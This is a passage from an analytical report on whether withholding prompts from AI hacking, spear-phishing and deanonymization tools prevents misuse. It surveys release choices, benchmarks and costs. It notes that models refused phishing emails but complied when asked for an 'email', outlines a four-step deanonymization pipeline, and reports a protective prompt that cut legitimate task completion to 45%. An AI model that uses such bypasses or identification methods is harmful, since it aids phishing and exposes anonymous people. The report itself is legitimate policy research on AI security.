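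The accompanying paper may fill in other gaps, since it has to explain how the tool works and why it was designed that way. It might mention, for example, that early versions guessed at missing doses and that the developer told the model not to. With the slot names, the fields, the tests and the paper, a programmer could probably work out the purpose of every line in the template. They would still lack the exact wording and any instructions that the developer added after seeing a failure but never wrote about.

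If the developer also runs the complete tool as a public service, users may be able to recover parts of the prompt from it.

Tests also let an outsider score a replacement prompt. A collection of a hundred letters with the correct summaries would be even better, and researchers often publish such collections so that others can check their results. Anyone who has one can try many prompts and keep the best, or have a program do it.

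### Finding a good prompt automatically

GEPA, the program that Agrawal and colleagues developed, starts with simple prompts and improves them by trial and error. It never changes the model's weights. The user supplies the system, a set of practice tasks, a way of scoring the results and a limit on the number of runs. GEPA then works as follows:

1. Divide the practice tasks into one set for learning and another for choosing between prompts. Score the starting prompts on every task in the second set.
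2. Pick one of the versions found so far, using the rule explained below.
3. Run that version on a few tasks from the learning set. Record what the model wrote, the scores and any feedback in words, such as an error message.
4. Show this record to a language model, along with one of the system's prompts, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better prompt.
5. Run the same few tasks with the new prompt. If the average score is no better, discard the new version. Otherwise, keep it and score it on every task in the set used for choosing.
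6. Go back to step 2 until the runs are used up, then return the version with the highest average.

The obvious rule for step 2 would be to pick the version with the best average so far, but the search then tends to get stuck making small changes to a single idea. GEPA instead looks at which version did best on each task. Imagine that it has found three templates for the clinic-letter program and has tested them on four letters, giving one point for each correct field:

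| Template | Letter 1 | Letter 2 | Letter 3 | Letter 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.50 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

Template A is the best on three letters and B on one, so GEPA picks A three times out of four and B the rest of the time. C has a higher average than B, but GEPA never picks it because it isn't the best on any letter. B evidently contains something that helps with the fourth letter, so building on both A and B could lead to a template that handles all four. When Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, it raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the template with the best average.

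They ran the full method on six ordinary tasks. The results for GPT-4.1 mini were:

| Task | Starting prompts | GEPA's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that require several documents | 38.0 | 69.0 |
| Following precise instructions | 47.8 | 52.7 |
| Checking claims against documents | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| Using an outside model without exposing private data | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 49.3 | 59.3 |
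| Mixed mathematics problems | 58.2 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 65.2 |

The gains from better prompts vary a lot between tasks. They are largest where the task involved a trick that the starting prompt didn't mention, and only about five or six points on three of the six tasks. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA's prompts raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, raised it to only 48.9 and took 24,000 runs per task. GEPA used about 3,900 runs on average, most of them to choose between versions of the prompts. It needed only 79 to 737 learning runs to find its best prompts.

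The prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 mini. Used unchanged, they raised its average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from prompts developed with GPT-4.1 mini itself. An outsider could therefore do much of the search on a small, cheap model. This differs from the PaperBench result, where new prompts seemed to suit some models and not others. The reason may be that GEPA's prompts mostly explain the task, while the PaperBench prompts were meant to change how a model goes about its work.

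An automatic search for better prompts can add expert knowledge that the model lacks. In a preliminary experiment, Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write low-level code for a new type of AMD chip. Even with up to ten tries and feedback on its errors, GPT-4o used only 4.3% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. Letting it consult technical manuals raised this to 16.3%. During the automatic search, called GEPA, the feedback on each failure could include relevant passages from the manuals. GEPA then added the useful information to the prompt. With a single prompt from this search, GPT-4o reached 26.9% without access to the manuals. So a program may be able to recover the knowledge in a withheld prompt if that knowledge is also in public manuals.

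These experiments give only indirect evidence about dual-use tools. A search like this needs practice tasks that a program can score. Ordinary software provides many such tasks, but in a field such as laboratory chemistry, checking a result may take days and expensive equipment. In phishing research, the result depends on how real people respond. Prompts should therefore be easiest to replace automatically when a computer can check whether the tool succeeded, as it can for many hacking tasks. Publishing a complete scoring system makes withheld prompts easier to replace, but other researchers need that system to check the results.

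### Rebuilding research software from papers

A misuser might also get an AI agent to write the missing parts. The closest evidence comes from tests in which agents rebuild an entire research project from its paper. This is a much bigger job than replacing a prompt, since the agent starts with no code.

Starace and colleagues at OpenAI designed PaperBench to measure this. An agent receives one of 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference, with some clarifications from the paper's authors, and has to write all the code needed to reproduce the results. It may browse the web but not look at the authors' code. The organisers run the agent's code on a fresh machine, and a language model grades it against a detailed list of requirements that one of the paper's authors helped to write. The 20 lists contain 8,316 requirements. Some cover whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran,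 and the rest whether its results match the paper.

In the main test at the April 2025 launch, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%, though o1 scored 24.4% with the second version of the agent. The team also recruited people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. On three of the papers, their best attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

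A cheaper version called PaperBench Code-Dev grades only whether the code looks correct and never runs it. Scores on it are much higher, and o1 got 43.4% at launch. In August 2026, Qwen, the team behind Alibaba's language models, published Code-Dev scores for several newer ones:

| Model | PaperBench Code-Dev score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8 |
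| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8 |

These scores aren't comparable to the 21.0% from the full benchmark. Comparing them with o1's 43.4% is fairer, though Qwen used a different scaffold and judge model. Even so, agents clearly got much better in sixteen months at writing code that matches a paper.

Progress on the full benchmark has been slower. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports 33.7% for AiScientist, a specialised system, with the better of its two models. OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored 29.5% with GPT-5.5. So agents were already good at writing code that looked right but still had trouble using it to reproduce the published results. At launch, an agent's scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48 for o1).

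Replacement prompts probably have a milder version of the same problem. A current model can write a sensible-looking prompt for almost any scaffold in a minute, but someone still has to run the tool to find out whether the new prompt works as well as the original and, if it doesn't, work out why.

Software is hard to rebuild from a paper partly because papers leave out details. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) separates what a paper states, such as its algorithms and measures, from what it leaves unstated, such as the default settings of common software and conventions from earlier work. The system lists everything the paper says must be in the code, looks for the unstated details in the public code of related projects, and checks each file against both. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 73.7 on Code-Dev. Someone replacing a withheld prompt could likewise borrow from the published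 prompts of similar tools.

General-purpose coding agents can also do this kind of work if they get good instructions. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) presents a "skill", a reusable set of instructions and checks for agents such as Codex and Claude Code. It specifies which records to keep and when the agent may count a result as matched. All twelve test runs met the conditions for completion. The skill is largely a prompt, and it makes up for missing information with instructions on how to work.

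### The missing measurement

No study has measured how many extra hours a misuser needs when only the prompts are missing. PaperBench withholds all the code. The website-hacking ablation removed the detailed instructions, but nobody then tried to replace them. The GEPA paper counts runs, not hours of human work, and its tasks were harmless.

Existing benchmarks could be adapted to measure how hard a tool's prompts are to replace. *NatureBench* (2026) mentions two, AutoExperiment and LMR-Bench, that test whether agents can recover a paper's results. AutoExperiment does this by hiding more and more of the code, and researchers could hide the prompts instead. In *ProgramBench*, agents have to write software that behaves like an existing program. Replacement prompts could similarly be judged by how the tool behaves with them, regardless of how much their wording differs from the originals.

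*What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) measures the performance gap between an original tool and a rebuilt version. For each task, it divides the difference between their scores by the higher score, then averages the results across tasks. If a tool scored 80% on a task with its original prompts and 60% with replacements, the gap for that task would be 20/80, or 25%. A study could give novices and experts the same scaffold without its prompts and record how long each group took to bring the average gap below, say, 10%. For a hacking agent, both groups could work on an isolated practice network.

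Until someone does this, any figure for the cost is a guess based on other figures. Fang and colleagues' website-hacking agent cost about $4.19 per run at 2024 prices. If improving its prompt automatically took as many learning runs as GEPA needed on ordinary tasks, those runs would cost about $330 to $3,100. Including the runs used to choose between versions of the prompt would make the total several times higher. A person who wrote a prompt by hand and revised it after watching ten runs would spend about $42 on the runs, which would take less than two hours in total with the ten-minute limit. Neither estimate shows how well the resulting prompt would work.

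The casual misusers in the cost model would spend at most 5 hours, and would need 2 hours even with the prompts. If a current AI model could help them write adequate replacements in 2 more hours, withholding the prompts would not stop any of them.

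## Release choices for AI hacking tools

Researchers who build hacking agents disagree about whether to release them, and both sides have published their reasons. The main examples of withholding come from a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which wrote three papers on such agents in 2024. The first described the website-hacking agent that could no longer exploit any of the hard flaws once the team removed its detailed instructions.

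### Three agents and a request from OpenAI

In that paper, from February 2024, Fang and colleagues outlined how the agent worked but withheld the full prompt, the titles of the six documents and the detailed steps for repeating the attacks. They offered the prompt and other details to researchers on request. They cited the custom in computer security of leaving out working attack code, and judged that a full release would do more harm than good. They told OpenAI, whose GPT-4 model the agent used, about their findings before publication, but they mention no request from the company.

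The team also ran the agent on about 50 real websites that seemed likely to be poorly maintained, and it found a flaw in one. They couldn't find contact details for the site's creator, so they didn't name the site.

In April 2024 Fang and colleagues turned to real software, collecting 15 "one-day" vulnerabilities, which are public flaws that some users have not yet patched. More than half were rated high or critical in severity. The researchers set up isolated copies of the affected software and gave the agent the public description of each flaw. With GPT-4, the agent exploited 87% of the flaws within five tries, and 40% of all its attempts succeeded. Nine other models and two widely used open-source security scanners exploited none, though several of the flaws were in types of software that the scanners can't check. They estimated the cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with $25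 for a human expert.

The scaffold for this agent was 91 lines of code, including debugging and logging, because it relied on existing software libraries for most of its functions. The prompt was 1,056 tokens, or roughly 800 words. A competent programmer could easily write a similar scaffold, so the prompt was the part most worth protecting. When the team told OpenAI about the results, the company asked them not to release their prompts publicly. They agreed and offered the prompts on request instead. The paper doesn't state whether the code was public, so this release can't be counted as code-only.

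Fang and colleagues also pointed to the 2020 paper on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, as a precedent for leaving out details on ethical grounds. The comparison is weak because a prompt is much easier to rebuild than a model like GPT-3.

The third paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, dealt with "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a system's owner doesn't know about. The agents had no description of the flaws either. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) divided the work among several agents because a single agent tended to settle on one type of attack and not try others. A planning agent explores the website, and a manager chooses among six specialist agents, which attempt the attacks. The system exploited 42% of 14 real flaws within five tries, about twice the rate of a single GPT-4 agent without descriptions.

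Much of this success came from how the agents worked together. When the researchers chose specialists at random instead of using the planner and manager, the success rate within five tries fell to about a sixth. Removing the documents that the specialists could consult lowered it by only 20%. The planner and manager have prompts of their own, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the code from the effect of the prompts. Still, this scaffold would probably have been more useful to an outsider than the earlier agent's 91 lines, and a code-only release would have given away more of the tool. The researchers released neither the code nor the prompts, because OpenAI had asked them to keep the agents confidential.

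| | Website agent | One-day agent | Zero-day system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the test | 15, in websites built for the test | 15, real and already public | 14, real, with no description given |
| Exploited within five tries | 73% | 87% | 42% |
| Code | Withheld | Not stated | Withheld |
| Prompts | On request | On request | Withheld |
| Main reason | The team's own judgement | OpenAI's request | OpenAI's request |

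These scores are now history: by late 2026 the leading models are far better at hacking than GPT-4 was.

### How other teams released their agents

Most teams in the field made a different choice, at least in the sample that Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, reviewed. This was a smaller forerunner of their audit of 54 papers. It covered 16 papers describing 15 prototypes, and a table in the review records what each paper released:

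| What the team released | Papers |
|---|---|
| Code and prompts | 10 |
| Example prompts but no code | 3 |
| Nothing public, but material on request | 2 |
| Neither code nor prompts | 1 |

The three papers in the sample that made neither code nor prompts public are all by the same Illinois research group.

None of the 16 was a release of code without prompts, and three teams published example prompts but kept their code private. However, the table has no category for code without prompts, so it might not show a release that left out only some of the prompts. Some papers that test the safeguards of AI models, such as *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) and *ADVERSA* (2026), come closer, with public code but without the full set of prompts that worked.

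The review's text doesn't quite match its table. According to the text, ten of 15 papers release their code, but its breakdown of the other five adds up to six, three with example prompts and three with nothing. The reviewers probably counted prototypes in some places and papers in others.

The rate of full releases in Happe and Cito's review may not hold for the whole field. They wrote or co-wrote three of the ten papers with full releases. Of the 13 papers they didn't work on, seven had full releases. They also chose their sample by searching for papers that cited either of two early tools, PentestGPT and their own wintermute. Both tools were public, and researchers who build on public tools may be more willing to publish their own. In the later audit, fewer than half of the papers had public source code.

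The review also found that the most common justification for the work, given in 60% of papers, was that defenders need to prepare for attackers who use AI. But only three papers gave concrete advice on detecting such attacks or fixing the flaws that the agent found. Some papers also played down the danger of their own tools. One reported that models using its system could fully carry out attacks in five of ten test networks and partly succeed in nine, yet it claimed in its ethics section that the system could do only limited harm because it had few capabilities. A team that defends a release by claiming limited harm should at least make sure that the claim is consistent with its results.

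### The case for publishing everything

Security professionals routinely publish tools that automate a whole type of attack, and companies use these tools to test their own systems. Happe and Cito think AI hacking agents are tools of this kind. Researchers who use an agent to find a flaw in a particular product should report it to the vendor before publishing the details. But the scaffold and prompts are not flaws in anyone's product, so their developers can publish them like any other testing tool. Happe and Cito distinguish such agents from software for secretly controlling computers after a break-in, which some companies sell only after checking the buyer's background.

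Happe and Cito accept that an agent's ability to act on its own could make an accident or misuse worse. They propose adding safeguards, such as requiring a person to approve risky steps, rather than withholding the tool. That would help honest users avoid accidents, but it wouldn't stop a criminal, who could delete the approval step from the published code. Happe and Cito leave the release decision to each team and say only that they themselves "lean towards transparency".

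In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) had already made a more detailed case. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions and an agent that attempts them. Without hints, the best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks, and no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The researchers discussed the three Illinois papers, acknowledged that their own agent could also help attackers, and decided to publish all their code and data.

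Cybench gives reproducibility as one of its main reasons for publishing its code. It concedes that published code can still contain mistakes, but argues that "obscurity can ensure irreproducibility". Some organisations, including OpenAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, had already tested models on hacking competitions without releasing the tasks, so outsiders could not run the same tests. Anyone can test a new model on Cybench's tasks with the same agent.

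In the one-day paper, Fang and colleagues noticed that another group's hacking agent seemed to perform much worse than theirs. They suspected that the prompt was the main reason but couldn't check, because the other group had not released the details of its agent. Fang and colleagues withheld their own prompt, which left readers in a similar position unless those readers requested and received it.

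Zhang, Perry and colleagues had several other reasons for publishing:

- Cybench's agent resembles Metasploit and other open-source testing tools, which security teams use widely even though criminals can use them too.
- Restrictions may hurt honest users more, because criminals can get equivalent tools on black markets.
- Other researchers had already released similar agents, so one more would add little risk.
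- Governments were considering regulation and needed public evidence of what the agents could do.

The comparison with Metasploit is reasonable for an agent that can do little more than existing tools. But the Cybench paper says that agents might soon far outclass those tools, and that releasing the benchmark could speed this up. It also says that the agents' weakness limits the current risk, but that limit disappears as the models improve.

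The point about similar agents works for a single release but not as a rule for the whole field, and Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to consider the field-wide rule.

The need for public evidence is a good argument for publishing the tests and their results, but a weaker one for publishing the agent. A government does not need the prompt to learn that an agent broke into 13 of 15 systems. It would need more access to check the claim, but it could get that privately.

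### The reply from the teams that withheld

The first two Illinois papers came out before Cybench, so they don't address it directly. A March 2025 revision of the zero-day paper cites Cybench, but Zhu and colleagues still withheld both code and prompts. They pointed to OpenAI's request, the group's earlier papers and what they considered best practice in cybersecurity.

Their main argument is that defenders need time to respond before attackers get a working method, and that an outline of the attack is enough to warn defenders. The group's first two papers, but not the zero-day paper, also offer material on request. This partly answers the objection about reproducibility, because it allows some outside checking without giving the prompts to everyone.

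The argument would be stronger if the papers explained how defenders should use the extra time. OpenAI was the obvious party to respond, since it could try to detect and block such use. Its service did not block the website agent when Fang and colleagues tested it. They expected that if OpenAI started blocking such agents, attackers could bypass the model's safeguards with known methods. None of the three papers reports a fix that would make the prompts safe to publish.

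The papers also don't say when OpenAI's request would expire. Security researchers learned to set such dates because some vendors used requests for secrecy to delay or prevent publication. Happe and Cito describe the policy of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. It normally gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix, then waits another 30 days before publishing the details. OpenAI and the Illinois group could have agreed on something similar, perhaps a review after a year. By then they would have known whether newer models had made the prompts more dangerous or unnecessary.

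A deadline would also have made it easier to judge OpenAI's motives. The company may have wanted to prevent attacks, but it also had a commercial interest in keeping the public from seeing prompts that turned its product into a hacking tool. The two papers that mention a request don't give the company's reasons.

### What withholding achieved

People could get an AI hacking agent without the Illinois group releasing one. PentestGPT and wintermute were already public, and the Cybench agent followed in August 2024. By Happe and Cito's review in June 2025, ten papers had public code and prompts.

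The withheld agents may still have been better than released ones such as Cybench's. Cybench's agent had trouble with all but the easier competition tasks, while the Illinois one-day agent exploited most of the real flaws in its test. But the one-day agent had a description of each flaw and five tries, and the main Cybench test allowed only one try, so the scores don't show which was more capable. If the Illinois agents were clearly better, withholding them may have denied attackers something useful for a while, but otherwise it mainly made the results harder to check.

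Evidence about actual misuse would help decide between the two positions. Two of the papers in Happe and Cito's review justified their work by citing evidence that attackers were already using language models. Such use is a reason to help defenders prepare, but it doesn't show that publishing a hacking agent makes attacks more common. An attacker might use an ordinary chatbot to write a few scripts and never download a research tool.

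The case against full release would be stronger with evidence that criminals had used a public agent and could not easily have carried out their attacks without it. Investigators may struggle to find such evidence, because an attacker can change the code, run it privately and leave behind only the traces of the attack. The company that runs the underlying model may see more, unless the attacker uses a model with public weights. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be only weak evidence that the open tools are harmless.

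### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US government allows researchers to publish AI security tools, and in one competition it required them to. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help, and DARPA made publishing these systems a condition of reaching the final.

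DARPA's *AIxCC Rules v5* (2024) required the seven finalists to publish their semifinal and final systems under an approved open-source licence within two weeks of the final in August 2025. DARPA could disqualify a team that failed to comply and publish its system anyway. DARPA (2024) expected the requirement to bring the technology to security specialists and software developers sooner.

The requirement covered "all source code and artifacts" that a team produced for its entry, including any models. The rules don't mention prompts separately, but a prompt written for the system would almost certainly count as an artifact. The rules exempted commercial products and intellectual property that predated the competition, so the commercial models inside the systems could stay closed, and a team might have been able to withhold a prompt it had written earlier. For new work, a code-only release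 would not have met the conditions.

In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Four of the seven teams released their systems on the day of the announcement, and the others were due to follow within weeks. DARPA maintains a public archive with links to the systems, the test challenges and the competition's own software.

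DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, argued that the release would give defenders an advantage while adversaries were also using AI. This argument is easier to make for these systems than for the Illinois agents. The competition gave up to six points for a repair and only two for proving that a flaw existed, so teams had a strong reason to build tools that fix what they find. To prove a flaw, a system only had to trigger abnormal behaviour such as a crash, which is well short of breaking into someone's computer. But an attacker could use only the part that finds flaws, especially against software whose maintainers don't run such tools.

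Access to the code allowed a much closer comparison than the teams' own descriptions would have. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied all seven systems, and at least two security experts reviewed the code of each. It relies mainly on the functions that were switched on in each team's submitted version and uses the teams' papers and blogs only as supplements. The teams had approached the same problem very differently. Trail of Bits, a security company that came second, avoided the most powerful reasoning models and broke the work into small, well-defined tasks for cheaper ones. The fourth-placed team, whose code was more than 90% AI-written, combined a simple design with 23 separate strategies for using language models.

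A published system can still be hard to use. In the AIxCC final, each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models over about 143 hours. Few volunteers who maintain open-source software could afford a similar budget, and most casual misusers couldn't either. To address this, Trail of Bits released an additional version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a typical laptop and works within the AI budget of an individual project (Trail of Bits, *Buttercup is now open source*, 2025). Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, announced that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, was taking on a project to make the competition's technology easier to use.

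In the cost model, this means c0 was high even though everything was public. These projects lower c0 both for maintainers who want to fix their software and for anyone who wants to find flaws and leave them unfixed.

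## Release choices for phishing and identification tools

Unlike hacking agents, which attack software, phishing and identification tools target people directly. Phishing tools write emails that trick someone into clicking a link or giving away a password, and identification tools work out who is behind an anonymous account. Most researchers who built such tools between 2024 and 2026 withheld their main prompts, though some of their papers include other prompts that an attacker could use.

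### An automated phishing tool

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool for spear phishing, or phishing with emails tailored to the recipient. An agent running on GPT-4o searches the web for information about a person and writes a profile of their work, interests and colleagues. The tool puts the profile into a prompt template, has a language model write the email, sends it and records whether the recipient clicks the link.

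The team tried the tool on 101 volunteers, whom they recruited mainly around universities. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. They learned about the phishing only afterwards. The team divided them at random into four groups:

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, toned down until mail filters let it through | 12% |
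| One email by human experts, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| Tailored emails from the tool alone | 54% |
| Tailored emails from the tool, checked and corrected by a person | 56% |

Each group had about 25 people, so one click changes a group's click rate by about four percentage points, and the difference between 54% and 56% isn't meaningful. The comparison with human experts is also rough. The experts wrote one general email for everyone in their group, and a mistake turned much of the text into a link in 11 of the 24 copies. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked. So the experiment doesn't show that the tool matches an expert who tailors every email. But the team took about 34 minutes to research and write a tailored email by hand, while the tool did it for about four cents.

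The template is more than 2,000 characters long, or roughly 350 words, and Heiding and colleagues left it out of the paper for security reasons. They don't mention releasing the tool's code, so this can't be counted as a code-only release either. The paper does describe the template, which sets the writing style, lists what the email should include, explains how to place the link and supplies the date so that the model can add a deadline. It also names the two persuasion guides the team used and prints an example email. The team found that most models refused to write a phishing email but usually complied when asked simply for an "email".

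A leaked copy of the template would probably work with many models. The team used it to write 50 emails with each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but sent only the Claude 3.5 Sonnet emails to real people.

Heiding and colleagues estimated that the whole tool took 260 hours to develop, or about $16,120 in wages. They calculated that a phisher in a low-wage country would need to target about 10,000 people to recover that cost, assuming that a typical share of clicks led to a payment. Someone who got the finished tool for free could profit from targeting far fewer people. The paper doesn't report how many of the 260 hours went into the template, so it's unclear from the estimate how much of this saving a code-only release would have given away.

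### Whether defence prompts are safe to publish

Heiding and colleagues also used language models to detect phishing, and they printed those prompts in full. In the larger of two tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how suspicious each email was. It caught 97% of the 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 15%.

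Publishing defence prompts while withholding attack prompts lets companies use a phishing-detection prompt to protect their staff, but the same prompt gives attackers a way to score drafts. An attacker can write several versions of an email and send the one the detector rates least suspicious. The attacker could also use the score in a program such as GEPA, which needs one to improve prompts by trial and error.

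Heiding and colleagues' own tool also used some of the prompts printed alongside the detection prompt for phishing. Besides suspicion, the models rated each email's relevance and writing quality, and an appendix explains that these two ratings help the tool choose templates for future phishing emails.

Printing the prompts probably did little harm, because each is only a sentence or two long. One tells the model to rate the quality of the writing from 0 to 100. Anyone could write that in a minute, and this is a better reason for publishing it than its use in defence. A long detection prompt that a company had tuned for its own mail system would be riskier to publish, because an attacker could practise against it. The wording of such prompts can matter a great deal. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that AI email agents failed more than 97% of the time in tests with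 system prompts that looked valid but had been optimised to cause failure.

Other defence prompts are much safer to publish. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would identify people in anonymised records. Each agent received two tables, only one of them anonymous, with one person in common. When the user asked for a particular person, Claude 4.5 found the match in 98% of cases. With a system prompt that told it to protect anonymity, this fell to 3%. The paper prints the whole prompt, which is of little use to attackers because they can leave it out of their own agents and it gives them no score to improve on. Publishing it also lets other researchers work on its main weakness, which is that it made Claude 4.5 refuse too much. The share of legitimate tasks the model completed fell from 99% to 45%.

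Separating attack prompts from defence prompts therefore works for prompts that restrain a model, but not for prompts that judge how good an attack is.

### Studies of persuasion

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt used to generate its phishing emails. The researchers surveyed 180 working adults in the US, who read emails written by GPT-4o and were told the emails were simulated. The least personal emails mentioned only the person's workplace, while the most personal also used their name, job, a coworker and a shared project. People said they would open the link in 32% of answers about the least personal emails and 43% of answers about the most personal.

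Francia and colleagues state that they don't release "prompts that are ready-to-use", but they print their prompt as an ordinary template with placeholders for the personal details. Anyone who filled in a name, a workplace and the other details would have the same prompt that the study used. The team did withhold the participants' data and the original emails, and released no tool for sending phishing emails.

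The prompt in *Engineered Persuasion* is probably less useful to a criminal than the one Heiding and colleagues withheld. It controls which facts go into an email but leaves the persuasive tactics to the model, whereas Heiding and colleagues tested and revised theirs to make the emails as persuasive as possible. Readers of *Engineered Persuasion* also need its prompt to see exactly what changed between the levels of personal detail.

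*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found in two survey experiments that seven leading models changed people's political attitudes more than standard campaign adverts did. The paper calls persuasion a legitimate part of democracy and says the danger lies in particular uses, such as foreign interference and large-scale misinformation. An honest campaign and a foreign propaganda operation could use the same prompt, so a developer can't prevent those uses by withholding only the harmful prompts.

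*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gives some idea of how much a prompt adds. People who discussed a topic with a model were 3.5 percentage points more likely than a control group to agree with the model's position afterward. Nearly all of the effect came from explicitly telling the model to argue for one side, and the researchers found no meaningful effect when the model discussed the topic without that instruction.

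The instruction matters a lot, but withholding it would achieve almost nothing because anyone can write "argue for this policy". The case for withholding a prompt would be stronger if someone had refined it by testing it on thousands of people, because an outsider would have to recruit thousands more to repeat the work.

### Naming the people behind anonymous accounts

In December 2025, Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 interviews that mentioned published work and had an AI agent search the web for it. The agent found the right publications for six of them. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Li described the method only in outline and withheld the code and detailed prompts.

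In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues followed Li's example when they tested a similar agent on a larger scale. Lermen had also worked on the phishing study. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so that they could check the agent's answers. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and web addresses. The agent then searched the web for the person.

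The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly, named 25 wrongly and gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of its answers were right (its precision). Running it cost $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are easier to identify than most anonymous users, so the agent would probably identify a smaller share of people who were trying to hide.

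They also built a separate program, a pipeline that compares large collections of accounts without searching the web. In one test, they split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later profile, at least a year apart. The pipeline had to find each person's later profile among 10,000 candidates, in four steps:

1. A language model turns each user's comments into a list of distinctive traits.
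2. The program converts the lists into numbers and finds the 15 candidates whose lists are most similar.
3. A language model picks the likeliest of the 15.
4. Another model repeatedly compares two proposed matches and judges which is more plausible. The program uses the results to rank all the matches, so that it can discard the doubtful ones.

With the cut-off set for 90% precision, the pipeline matched 67% of the users. An older method, which compared the forums people had posted in, matched 0.4%.

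Lermen and colleagues withheld the web agent, its exact prompts and tool settings, the pipeline's code and the data. But they printed four of the prompts for the Reddit test in an appendix. One filters out uninformative comments, and the others carry out steps 1, 3 and 4. The step 4 prompt is missing its examples, but the other three are complete. The step 1 prompt describes which kinds of details are rare and lasting enough to identify someone, which is expert knowledge that the code wouldn't reveal. They also named the models and described the ranking method, so a competent programmer could rebuild this pipeline without much guesswork.

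| Study | Code | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Release not mentioned | Phishing template withheld, rating prompts printed |
| Francia and colleagues | Analysis code promised, no tool for sending emails | Phishing prompt printed with slots |
| Li | Withheld | Withheld |
| Lermen and colleagues, web agent | Withheld | Withheld |
| Lermen and colleagues, Reddit pipeline | Withheld | Four printed, one without its examples |
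| Ko and colleagues | Public | Protective prompt printed, one attack prompt released with the code, web search strategies withheld |

Ko and colleagues came closest to a code-only release. They released an attack prompt that matches film ratings to anonymous records from a well-known old dataset, but withheld strategies for finding people on the open web, where misuse could do more damage.

### Whether a widely available ability is worth withholding

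Lermen and colleagues defend publishing their paper by arguing that "these capabilities are already widely available" and that any moderately sophisticated person could do the same. They withheld the code because, they say, releasing it would make it "trivial" to try the attack on truly anonymous people.

Both claims can be true if they apply to different people. Withholding the code only delays a programmer who wants to identify the members of a forum, because they can build their own pipeline. A jealous former partner with no programming skills might give up without it. Publishing the paper alerts the public to the danger, while releasing the code would mostly help people who couldn't have written it.

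This explanation fits the pipeline better than the web agent. According to the paper, the team "simply" gave leading agents a summary of someone's profile and asked who it was. Li reports that anyone could carry out the attack with a few prompts, and that ordinary chatbots with web search did about as well as the program. Li cites this ease both as evidence that publishing the paper adds little risk and as a reason to withhold the prompts. But if the prompts are that easy to write, withholding them stops only people who would paste in a prompt but wouldn't write one. That may include a few stalkers, so the precaution has some value, but it can't protect many people.

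Lermen and colleagues published prompts for the pipeline, which took more design work, but withheld those for the agent, which they say needed little prompting. They don't explain the difference. They may have thought the agent was more dangerous because it can target a single person on the open web, whereas the pipeline needs two large collections of profiles.

Other experts have already identified interviewees without Li's prompts. Ko and colleagues used their own agent on the same interviews and also identified six people, though they couldn't tell whether these were the same six. Lermen and colleagues believe they identified nine. All these researchers are specialists, so their success doesn't show how well a novice would do.

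Newer models can identify anonymous writers with even less help. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a simple prompt and no tools or web access. The model correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. This works best for people whose writing was in the model's training data, so withholding a tool's code or prompts would do little to protect them.

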